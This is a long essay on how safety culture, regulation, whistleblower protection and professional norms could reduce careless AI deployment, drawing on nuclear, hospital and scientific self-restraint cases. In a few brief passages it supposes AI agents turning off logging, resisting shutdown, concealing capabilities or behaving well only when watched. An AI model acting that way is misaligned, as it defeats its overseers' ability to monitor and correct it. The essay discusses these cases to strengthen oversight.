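The risk of each decision, p, probably changes as systems become more capable and companies get used to taking chances. Suppose p starts at 0.25 per cent and doubles every ten decisions, reaching 4 per cent for the last ten of 50. The overall risk, P, is then 54.4 per cent. Halving the risk of only the last ten decisions would reduce P to 44.0 per cent, while halving the risk of only the first forty would reduce it to 44.9 per cent. A developer that becomes less cautious just as its systems become powerful could therefore lose most of the benefit of its earlier care. If testing improves faster than the systems do, p will fall instead, and care will matter most at the beginning.

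These failures can occur together, and nobody knows the value of p for any real deployment. The formula is useful mainly for showing that the remedy helps most when the dangerous period is short, the least careful developers improve, and people can recover from some of the mistakes.

### Better motives and stronger institutions

Changing motives might also help indirectly. In a note, Bostrom suggests that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might become more cooperative and support the stronger governance he favours. This could happen even if the change was too small to stop any particular person from doing harm.

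He is referring to the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who think that human morality evolved for small groups with simple tools and is unfit for a world where a few people could destroy everything. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they argue that moral education is probably not enough, and that scientists should look for drugs, genetic changes or other biological ways to make people more altruistic and just. They admit that such techniques are not imminent and might come too late.

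Persson and Savulescu's direct argument concerns malice, and it has the weakness that Bostrom identified. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* objects that their treatment would only reduce malevolence, while the danger they want to eliminate remains if a single malevolent person escapes treatment. The philosopher John Harris pointed out that incompetent people with powerful weapons are dangerous too. Persson and Savulescu had concentrated on wickedness to make the case for moral enhancement, but they agreed that negligence may be just as much of a problem.

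The indirect argument holds even if moral enhancement does not reach everyone. Persson and Savulescu (2012), in *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, claim that liberal democracies can stop climate change only if their citizens care more about future generations and people in other countries. Citizens who cared more would presumably accept costly climate policies, and a majority would be enough to pass them.

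Something similar could happen among AI developers. A company that wants to test its models properly but fears losing to less careful rivals has a reason to support rules that bind them all, whereas a company that doesn't care about the danger does not. Making companies care might therefore increase support for regulation, even if competition stopped them from acting on their concern in the meantime.

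One obstacle to reducing carelessness is psychological. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, argue that evolution has left people caring more about family and friends than strangers, more about particular individuals than statistical lives, and more about the near future than the distant one. The victims of a careless AI deployment would mostly be strangers whom the developer would know of only as a statistical risk. People who would be horrified by a disaster may still do little to make it less likely. Persson and Savulescu were responding to Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan, who had argued that social and cultural change can widen moral concern more than Persson and Savulescu allowed. The two sides disagree less than this suggests, since Persson and Savulescu describe biological methods as one means among several.

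The main objection is that the argument is circular. Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work*, points out that if people are too flawed to solve their problems, they are also too flawed to run the institution meant to improve them, and any policy they design will have the same flaws. *Moral Enhancement as a Collective Action Problem* (2018) adds that the treatment would have to work similarly on most people's brains, and that many healthy volunteers would have to risk their health in trials. The project therefore needs much of the cooperation it is meant to produce.

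The objection also applies to AI developers. A company that underestimates the danger will tend to support rules based on that underestimate, and may sincerely think the rules are strict.

But if the objection means that flawed people can never improve one another, it would also rule out ordinary moral education. Andersson accepts this when a reader raises it, and says he believes traditional education works. The same reader argues that people who usually judge well, but sometimes fail catastrophically, can use their good judgement to guard against the failures. This seems right for carelessness, because a regulator can notice that a developer skipped a test without being wiser than the developer in general, and it helps that the regulator has no product to launch.

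Another reader thinks institutions should come before better motives. France and Germany stopped fighting after they tied their economies together, and the campaign that eradicated smallpox depended more on international organisations than on any improvement in human nature. If that is the usual order, better motives among developers may be more a result of the governance Bostrom favours than a way to achieve it.

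## Safety culture and its record in other industries

People who run nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals have spent decades trying to turn their wish to avoid accidents into careful work. Much of this effort concerns safety culture, the shared habits and values that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other aims. Their record helps show whether anyone can teach an organisation to be careful.

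### From Chernobyl to a definition

After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that plants needed a "nuclear safety culture" as well as formal procedures, and the term entered the industry. The idea was slightly older. An investigation of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, quoted in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014), attributed the main deficiencies in reactor safety to "management problems" rather than hardware.

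The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2011 *Safety Culture Policy Statement* defines nuclear safety culture as the core values and behaviours that result when leaders and individuals collectively commit to "emphasize safety over competing goals". It lists nine traits of a good culture. Some, such as respect and clear communication, would suit any workplace, but others are more demanding. Staff should feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation, and they should keep questioning conditions that everyone else has come to accept. The commission cares most about how people behave when safety conflicts with production, schedule or cost.

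The statement was still among the NRC's *Commission Policy Statements* in August 2026, but it has never had the force of law. The NRC tells the companies it regulates that they must work out for themselves how to apply it.

### How a safety culture is supposed to prevent accidents

Employees learn what their organisation values by watching what its leaders do when safety costs time or money. Morrow and colleagues expect workers who see managers put safety ahead of production to think of working safely as normal and within their control, and so to follow procedures. They expect workers who see managers put production first to take short cuts, each of which opens another gap in the plant's defences.

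Leaders can also teach people that bad news is unwelcome. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper about what AI developers could learn from past disasters, gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would badly hurt the value of its bonds. The bank then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers rushed to withdraw their money.

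The people closest to the work usually notice a danger first, so a good culture makes it safe to report one. In 1996 the NRC issued a policy on the freedom to raise concerns, after workers at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut suffered retaliation for whistleblowing. Many organisations with good safety records also practise "blameless" investigation. They ask what made a mistake easy to make, because someone who expects punishment has a reason to hide the next one. Aviation and medicine have reporting schemes that protect people who disclose hazards. In the deployment formula given earlier, these reports correct p, the decision-makers' estimate of the probability of disaster.

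A safety report is useful only if someone can act on it. Kroll and colleagues say culture lets a junior pilot overrule a senior one when safety requires it. They add that the override will stand only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. Otherwise people have to argue about that trade-off each time, usually under pressure, as NASA and its contractor did before the *Challenger* launch.

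Site Reliability Engineering, a discipline used at software companies, is a working example of safety culture. A company that follows it decides in advance how much downtime an online service may have, an allowance engineers call the error budget. Once the service has used up its budget, the company holds back new features. Leaders can usually override the rule, but they have to justify doing so in a written review, which the company's culture deliberately makes unpleasant.

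Finally, organisations can learn from accidents that nearly happened. In 2002 the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio turned out to be badly degraded. There was no disaster, but the NRC revised its inspections to detect weaknesses in safety culture sooner. Kroll and colleagues write that disasters often "incubate" for long periods, and that reliable organisations treat small irregularities as signs of what is incubating.

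In the earlier example of the company that launched an AI agent before the tests were finished, a better culture could have stopped the launch at several points. The chief executive might have delayed an earlier launch and praised the person who asked for the delay. An engineer might have reported the missing tests, and a standing rule might have blocked the launch until the results arrived. If one of the four previous agents had misbehaved slightly, someone might have investigated. A reporting channel alone would have documented the problem without preventing it.

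### Do organisations with better cultures have fewer accidents?

The nuclear industry long believed in safety culture without much evidence. In *Safety Culture*, a survey for the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards, Sorensen (2002) noted how widespread the belief was. Sorensen argued that research could not progress until someone had defined the term, listed its attributes and established a link with safe operation.

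Most studies of that link measure safety climate, which is how far employees think their organisation values safety. Researchers survey employees and compare the answers with accident records. Morrow and colleagues summarise three meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) published between 2006 and 2010. The correlation between climate and accidents or injuries ranged from −0.22 to −0.39, so workplaces with a better climate tended to have fewer accidents. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures share 5 to 15 per cent of their variation.

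The correlation between climate and safe behaviour was stronger, at 0.43 to 0.61, but employees reported their own behaviour, and those who think well of the company may also think well of their own conduct.

The nuclear study by Morrow and colleagues has better outcome measures than most. The 2010 survey had responses from 2,876 people at 63 American sites, covering 97 per cent of the country's nuclear plants. It had 60 scored questions on nine themes, such as management's commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns, and the quality of training. The researchers compared each site's average answers with 11 performance measures from 2010 and again from 2011, including unplanned reactor shutdowns, problems inspectors found, and safety complaints to the regulator.

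Sites with better scores did better on six of the 11 measures in the same year and seven in the following year. At the usual significance threshold, chance would produce about one such result in 22 comparisons, although some of the measures overlap. The significant correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.45. Only unplanned shutdowns, the plant's handling of known problems, and the chemical purity of its systems showed a significant link in both years.

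These correlations are modest, but the effect they would imply is not trivial. In 2010 the sites averaged 1.05 unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, with a standard deviation of 1.27, and the correlation with culture was −0.37. If culture caused the whole of that correlation, raising a site's score by one standard deviation, roughly from average to better than five sites in six, would prevent

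0.37 × 1.27 ≈ 0.47

shutdowns per 7,000 hours, or nearly half the average.

Culture may well not be the whole cause. Poor performance could itself lower the score, for example if a run of shutdowns worsened employees' opinion of their managers. A well-funded plant with good managers might also have both happier staff and better equipment. Morrow and colleagues say that a single survey cannot establish cause.

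Studies that follow workplaces over time should help, because an accident cannot affect a questionnaire that people filled in before it happened. Their results are mixed. One of the meta-analyses found a stronger link in six studies that counted accidents after the questionnaire (0.35) than in 25 that counted earlier accidents (0.22), which counts against the idea that the link exists only because accidents worsen people's opinions of safety. But a five-year study found that climate did not predict accidents directly, although it predicted how safely people worked, and safe working predicted fewer accidents the next year. The effect of climate could be real but too indirect to detect.

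In the nuclear results, hardly anything correlated with the theme of personal responsibility, which covered statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". Almost everyone agreed with these statements, with an average score of 6.54 out of 7. Asking AI researchers whether they personally care about safety would probably reveal just as little. Questions about whether staff promptly identify and report problems were much more informative. Sites that scored badly on these had more complaints to the regulator in both years, perhaps because employees had lost faith in their plant's own procedures.

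None of this shows how to improve a poor culture. Morrow and colleagues quote the psychologist Edgar Schein, who held that organisations find it much easier to build on their culture's strengths than to change the culture. In a later review for the NRC, PNNL, a US government laboratory, called for more attention to how organisations create and maintain a safety culture.

### Hospitals that tried to change

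Hospitals offer a better test, because many of them have introduced safety programmes deliberately, and because infections and deaths are common enough to count.

The best-known programme is the Keystone project, which began in Michigan's intensive-care units. Doctors there often insert a tube, called a central line, into a large vein, and it can infect the blood. More than 100 units adopted a checklist of five practices, including washing hands properly and removing lines that patients no longer needed. The project also tried to change how staff worked together, through regular workshops, weekly calls and a safety programme in each unit. Infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 for every 1,000 days that patients had a line in place.

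This first study had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how many infections would have disappeared anyway. Between 2009 and 2011, a government agency in England repeated the project, under the name Matching Michigan, in more than 200 units, which joined in four groups at different times. By the end, adult units had 1.48 infections per 1,000 days, almost the same as Michigan's figure. But the groups still waiting to join had been improving just as fast as the groups already taking part. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, were also falling at the same rate.

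For *Explaining Matching Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) spent about 910 hours in 19 units, 17 of them in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. One of the 17 units had transformed its practices and culture in response to the programme, five had stepped up work they were already doing, and the other 11 had changed little.

Part of the explanation is that English units had less left to change, because the health department had been promoting nearly the same practices since 2007. Many doctors and nurses also saw the programme as one more order from a government that punished hospitals for missing targets, and some suspected that officials would use their infection figures against them. In Michigan, a university and the state hospital association had led the project, and the units met repeatedly and came to feel part of a common effort. English units attended two training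 events and mostly ignored the conference calls. Some also had trouble understanding what the cultural part of the programme required.

Two later studies with comparison groups, both cited by Dixon-Woods and colleagues, suggest that Michigan's success was real. One found that deaths in hospital fell more at 95 Keystone hospitals than at 364 others in the region, though deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. The other was a randomised trial outside Michigan, in which hospitals using the programme improved by more than the general downward trend. That is the strongest evidence that a deliberate programme can make a well-meaning organisation safer.

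The programme is weaker evidence about culture because it combined cultural change with better antiseptic and full sterile drapes, and those two measures on their own have reduced infections by comparable amounts. Better teamwork may have been a by-product.

Surgical checklists have a similar history. In 2009 a study of the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist reported that the checklist had cut deaths in hospital from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, and complications from 11 to 7 per cent. Almost 6,000 hospitals around the world took it up or expressed interest. Ontario's health ministry pushed all the province's hospitals to adopt checklists and made them publish how often they used them.

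*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted its checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could have been chance, and the complication rate barely changed. The result is compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise, so a modest benefit is possible, but the near-halving of deaths seen in 2009 is ruled out.

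Nearly all the large community hospitals in Ontario reported using the surgical checklist in 99 or 100 per cent of operations. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, doubted these figures (*Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, The Hospitalist, 2014). A nurse can tick the boxes while the surgeon starts work. Urbach and colleagues noted that the only later studies to match the 2009 results were those that added team training or a wider safety system.

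Evidence from hospitals suggests that a programme works best when the people who must change see it as their own and it alters how they work together. Compulsion seems more likely to produce compliance on paper. The English and Canadian programmes were also introduced quickly and on a large scale, which is how a government worried about AI would probably act.

### What governments and reformers ask of AI developers

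Regulators have begun to ask AI developers for something like a safety culture. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which includes a measure on promoting a "healthy risk culture". The code suggests looking for signs such as leaders who explain the company's safety rules to staff, freedom to challenge decisions about risk, and anonymous surveys showing that employees feel able to raise concerns.

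American law relies more on individual employees. California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that states which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. It also prohibits retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or their superiors, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the EU, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act from August 2026.

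These protections have gaps when employees report carelessness. The Californian rule covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires the danger to be "specific and substantial", which an employee may find hard to show if they know only that nobody has checked. An ordinary engineer who notices a skipped test has to rely on general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report law-breaking, and skipping a test may be legal.

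A proposal for a different setting would solve part of this problem. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. It suggests protecting anyone who discloses information in the reasonable belief that doing so would make a catastrophe less likely. The project would have a dissent channel that had to resolve disputes as well as record them, and a representative would speak for dissenters to keep their names secret. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause themselves.

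She also shows that organisations can design systems that deliver bad news faster. In 1959 the US government set up a system called CRITIC for sending urgent intelligence to the White House. In its first year, delivery time fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. Reporting that a model has become dangerous is harder, because staff must first agree on what counts as dangerous. She recommends setting the threshold for a report well below the threshold for a pause.

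### What the companies have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The scale runs from 0, for no mention of the subject, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment.

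Overall scores ran from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54. The gap between the median and this best combination was widest in risk governance, at 20 per cent against 75. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and what the company does about its culture. Stelling and colleagues suspect that companies are slow to adopt practices that banks and nuclear operators have used for years, whereas methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet.

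Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or lower on risk culture. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75 per cent, for describing regular safety drills and building awareness of risk into engineers' daily work. Anthropic got 50 per cent, largely for compulsory information security training. xAI also got 50 per cent, for saying it might survey its employees about future developments in AI. Even these middling scores were for promises that would do little to stop a careless launch.

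Commitments to let people speak up varied more. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each scored 90 per cent. Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of its policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board of directors for complaints about the executive in charge of the policy. OpenAI scored 25 per cent because it mentioned a whistleblower policy in its framework but did not promise there not to retaliate.

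Few of the frameworks gave anyone independent authority to stop work. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail, and seven companies did not mention internal audit. OpenAI had a well-defined safety advisory committee, but the company's leaders could make decisions without it. By contrast, ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to launch a model.

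The study scores companies' documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the companies' conduct may be better or worse, because a careful company might write little down and another might ignore what it promised. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the safety information that its framework had led people to expect. Their method checks whether a company has described a process, not whether the process is good. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which scored third overall. The scores are also dated, since Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, though it explained why at length.

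After Ontario, the main problem looks like the gap between written policy and practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors judge a developer's culture as well as its written policies, using a scale from safety engineering. The scale runs from "pathological" organisations, which deny problems and look for someone to blame, to "generative" ones, which look for hidden weaknesses before these cause an incident. An auditor could interview staff, compare their accounts with the records, and check what happened to the last few people who objected. However, qualified auditors are scarce.

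### Can anyone install a culture?

Kroll and colleagues would expect much of this to fail. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey, who complained that engineers treat culture like an operating system they could install. In their view, culture grows out of an organisation's history, norms and distribution of power. It determines which safety actions people can take and which seem legitimate, but it does not carry them out.

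Some think that copying the outward parts of a good safety culture can do harm, because people then believe they have dealt with the problem. Some companies appoint an official critic to find fault with plans, but experiments on team decisions have found that such a critic has limited effect when the others know the dissent is a formality. Documentation can also become what the accounting scholar Michael Power called "expensive but meaningless rituals".

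They conclude that forces outside an organisation mostly determine its safety culture. If safety serves a company's long-term interests, the company may be able to hold itself to safe practice. If not, the pressure must come from regulation or something like it. They observe that the nuclear, chemical, aviation and finance industries changed when they recognised that their survival depended on safe practice.

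This criticism is right about documents and job titles, but it does not show that deliberate change is impossible. The randomised hospital trial outperformed the trend, and one of the 17 English units transformed itself. Kroll and colleagues offer their own counterexample, Site Reliability Engineering, which they describe as a successful political movement inside technology companies. Its advocates persuaded leaders to commit in advance to reliability, even when that meant delaying a product. Software engineers can therefore accept a rule that stops a launch.

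It is less clear whether they would accept one for catastrophic risk. An online service that keeps failing loses customers, so carelessness hurts the company quickly and repeatedly, which may not be true of an AI disaster. Site Reliability Engineering also accepts some failure as reasonable in exchange for new features, which would be a poor way to manage a risk of mass death.

### Learning when the worst accident comes too late

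Aviation safety rules are commonly said to be "written in blood" because many were developed in response to fatal accidents. If an AI disaster were irreversible, nobody would be in a position to write the rules afterwards. Stelling and colleagues give this as one reason methods from older industries may not be enough. They add that AI capabilities can improve suddenly, competition rewards speed, and an AI system might conceal what it can do.

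Kroll and colleagues disagree that AI needs a new approach to safety. They think AI systems are not so different from other complex technology, and they reject discussion of hypothetical future disasters when it distracts from how harm arises in existing systems.

Serious accidents at nuclear plants are extremely rare, so operators and regulators study smaller events that happen more often, such as unplanned shutdowns. An AI company, which also has few catastrophes to learn from, could do the same. If an agent turns off the logging on a test server, nobody gets hurt, but the company learns that its agents may do this and can ask why nobody expected it. The company could also hold "premortems", in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the reasons. This makes it easier for people to voice doubts they would otherwise keep quiet.

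Studying small events helps prevent large ones only if both have the same causes. Morrow and colleagues found that the rate of ordinary workplace accidents at nuclear sites was the only measure with no significant link to the overall culture score in either year. A plant with few such accidents can still have a dangerous reactor. Similarly, an AI company that counted rude or inaccurate answers might learn very little about whether its agents would resist being shut down.

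Someone also has to record the small events. In 2026 the NRC approved changes to its reactor inspections. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the changes will lead inspectors to document fewer findings of very low safety significance. This may be a sensible use of inspectors' time, but it will also leave fewer of the kind of records that researchers used to link culture with performance.

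AI developers also face a difficulty that nuclear operators do not, because a capable model might behave better when it is being watched. If it did, a record without incidents could mean either that the system was safe or that it was waiting for a chance to misbehave, and staff might grow more confident as the danger increased. A good safety culture would then have to make people suspicious of reassuring results, which is harder than teaching them to report alarming ones.

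A safety culture would also have to lead developers to look for dangers that no one has yet identified. Nine of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero for commitments to do this, and none scored above 10 per cent.

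## Professional norms among researchers and engineers

A professional norm is a shared expectation within an occupation about how its members should behave. Unlike a company's safety culture, it stays with employees who change jobs, and it can restrain someone whose employer is careless and whose country has no relevant law.

Some of this happens in training, when people learn that certain things are not done. Researchers also care what colleagues think of them, partly because a good reputation helps them get jobs and students. People with rare skills can refuse to work on a project. Journals can reject the results, funders can withhold grants, and employers can dismiss the offender. In the deployment formula given earlier, training may raise w, the weight someone gives to harm to others, while the outside pressures mostly lower B, the benefit of going ahead.

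The outside pressures work better on a university biologist than on a frontier AI company, which can publish on its own website, gets its money from investors and customers, and is itself the employer. But the company does need staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. The employees weren't asking for more caution, but they would have had the same power if they had been.

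### Codes and licences

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code's effect on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

Participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of its culture. The rest read that the ACM code was, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then faced 11 dilemmas, many based on questions programmers had posted online. For each, they chose between two courses of action or said they were unsure.

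The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars kept pollution within legal limits only when it detected an inspection. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

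The groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed an effect if the code changed the decisions of one participant in ten. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so it had some moral prompting too. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, while others found no effect. Participants in the ACM experiment had no colleagues to impress or career to lose, so it tested only whether reading a code changes people's decisions.

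Stories may work better than principles. When McNamara and colleagues asked students afterwards about news stories, 19 mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of those 19 had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But students who follow such news may already have been more scrupulous.

Medicine and parts of engineering enforce their codes through licences, and a doctor who loses a licence cannot practise for any employer. Engineers can lose theirs for carelessness. In 1981 two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. The engineering firm had approved a change to the supports without doing the calculation that would have revealed the danger. Missouri revoked the licences of two of the firm's engineers, although neither was convicted of a crime.

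A licence also helps an employee say no. If a manager asks an engineer to approve an unchecked design, she can answer that signing might end her career, and the manager knows that any licensed replacement would have the same reason to refuse.

Software engineers have mostly worked without licences. The ACM opposed licensing them in 1999. An American licensing exam for software engineers opened in 2013 and closed six years later, after only 81 people had taken it. In 2018 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed a version of the Hippocratic oath for people who work on AI. An oath might make them feel that they belong to a profession with standards, but nobody could stop someone who broke it from working.

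Proposals for AI licences mostly concern companies or models. Altman, for example, asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency that would license the most powerful models. Licensing individual developers would be harder than licensing structural engineers, because no calculation shows whether an AI system is misaligned, whereas the Kansas City engineers left out a calculation that any competent colleague could have done. A licence could still cover a narrower duty, such as certifying that the planned tests have finished. That would probably have stopped the company in the earlier example from giving its agent control of the servers a week too soon.

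### How physicists came to keep fission secret

The best-documented attempt at scientific self-restraint concerns the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard had feared since the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could be used to make such a bomb. When he learned in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, he tried to persuade the few teams in the field to stop publishing. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed what happened next in *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

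A chain reaction is possible only if each splitting atom releases enough neutrons to split others. A group at Columbia University in New York and another under Frédéric Joliot in Paris were measuring this. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, thought publication was basic to scientific morality, and his first response to Szilard was "Nuts!" In March he gave way because Szilard and Edward Teller were in the majority, and the group held back its papers. Prominent British physicists promised their support, another American team agreed to withhold future results, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

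Joliot's team refused. Whoever published first would get the credit, and the French thought they might need it to raise money for nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only sponsors, as far as they knew, were two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. A mistaken news report had probably also convinced them that an American team had already published the same discovery.

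The Columbia group gave up and published too. Later that April the French estimated that each split atom released between three and four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed.

A second attempt, begun around June 1940, worked. Gregory Breit wrote to journal editors, asking them to send papers on fission to a committee of fellow physicists before printing them. The committee would hold back the sensitive ones and eventually publish them with their original dates, so that authors kept credit for their discoveries. Within a few weeks Breit had imposed complete censorship on American fission research, with no government involvement. By then German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the leading laboratory at Berkeley, wrote that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

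Fermi had by then found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but kept it quiet when a senior colleague asked. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and relied instead on a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

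The physicists had only agreed to hide their work from an enemy. Many of them went on to build the bomb, so Breit's success is weak evidence that scientists will refrain from making something dangerous.

### Biologists' attempts at restraint

In 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, for fear of creating dangerous microbes. Any laboratory that had mastered the technique could have gone ahead and perhaps become famous for it, but none is known to have done so. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the risk.

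The following year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, issued rules for the laboratories it paid for. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and lost some of his federal grants. Researchers had to rely on the voluntary norm for only months before a funder's rules took over. The experiments that had worried Berg's group also turned out much safer than it had feared.

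By late 2011, teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin had already done the dangerous work of altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, and each had a paper that would bring it worldwide attention. An American advisory board urged *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research, which they extended to about a year. The board changed its mind after seeing revised versions, and both journals published the papers that summer. Bostrom suspects that the attempt at censorship backfired, because the controversy drew extra attention to the results.

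A norm can also fail because of one person. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use gene editing to create babies until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born after he altered a gene in their embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV.

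He Jiankui seems to have expected admiration when he announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018. Many fertility clinics could have done the same with help from a gene-editing specialist, and the reward was fame. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, and some had objected privately, but none of them stopped him. After the announcement his university dismissed him, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The punishment may have discouraged imitators, but the twins had already been born. He meant no harm, and is closer to a reckless AI developer than to the people Bostrom describes who would cause mass destruction on purpose.

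Biologists are now trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. The main molecules of life each come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things overwhelmingly use only one of them. A bacterium built from the opposite forms might evade immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that prey on ordinary bacteria. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) recounts that scientists first raised the danger in 1992, but that the US National Science Foundation still awarded $4 million in 2019 to a team that wanted to build mirror cells. Chinese and European funders supported related work.

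In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. JCVI, an American genetics institute, notes that several of them had long hoped to make such bacteria themselves. Several American funders have since ruled out paying for the work. A committee of UNESCO, the United Nations' science and culture agency, recommended a global moratorium, though major scientific bodies had not adopted one by early 2026. In July 2026, Ireland knew of no group still trying to make mirror bacteria (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026).

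This is the most impressive voluntary restraint of the five cases, but researchers have given up very little. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, notes that the clearest benefit of mirror bacteria would be manufacturing mirror-image molecules for medicines, which chemists can already make by conventional means. Nobody could build the bacteria yet, and Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that it might become possible in ten to 30 years.

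Researchers agree less about restraint when it would mean giving up greater benefits. Building a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would bring mirror life closer but could also make useful drugs easier to produce. According to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), some scientists regard this as a red line, while others worry about stifling valuable research.

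Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe told Ireland that scientists and officials tend to think at first that self-regulation may be enough. When she describes scenarios such as covert work on a mirror-based weapon, many conclude that current arrangements are insufficient.

### Is restraint only for those with little to lose?

Bostrom calls scientific self-censorship "fairly half-hearted and ineffectual". In a note to his paper he blames the ethos of science. Scientists want to draw every ball from his urn of inventions as quickly as possible and show it to everyone, and whoever contributes most to this counts as the best scientist. Most fields also lack the incentives, security expertise and means of enforcement to censor themselves effectively. Even if a few journal editors agreed on a standard, a frustrated author could go to a laxer journal or put the paper online.

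He probably overstates this. He mentions Szilard's "partial successes" but not Breit's committee, which controlled an entire country's publications in its field. He also concedes that successful suppression might leave no public trace, so failures are easier to find. And several of the biologists who warned against mirror bacteria had wanted to create them.

The five cases also fit a less flattering explanation, that scientists hold back when they have little to lose. Berg's colleagues lost a few months of work, and the mirror biologists lost a distant goal. Joliot's team refused to hold back when doing so would have risked the credit for a great discovery. The flu researchers paused their experiments but did not give up their papers.

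Others can reduce what people lose by holding back, however. The physicists who withheld papers at Breit's request would have faced much the same loss as Joliot if Breit had not promised to protect their claims to priority. Szilard had suggested paying young physicists extra if they had to keep their work secret before they had made a name. It is harder to think of an equivalent for an AI company that delays a launch, because a certificate showing that its model was ready first would not bring back customers who had gone to a rival.

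### Norms among AI researchers

The largest appeals for restraint in AI have been open letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published one asking all developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused.

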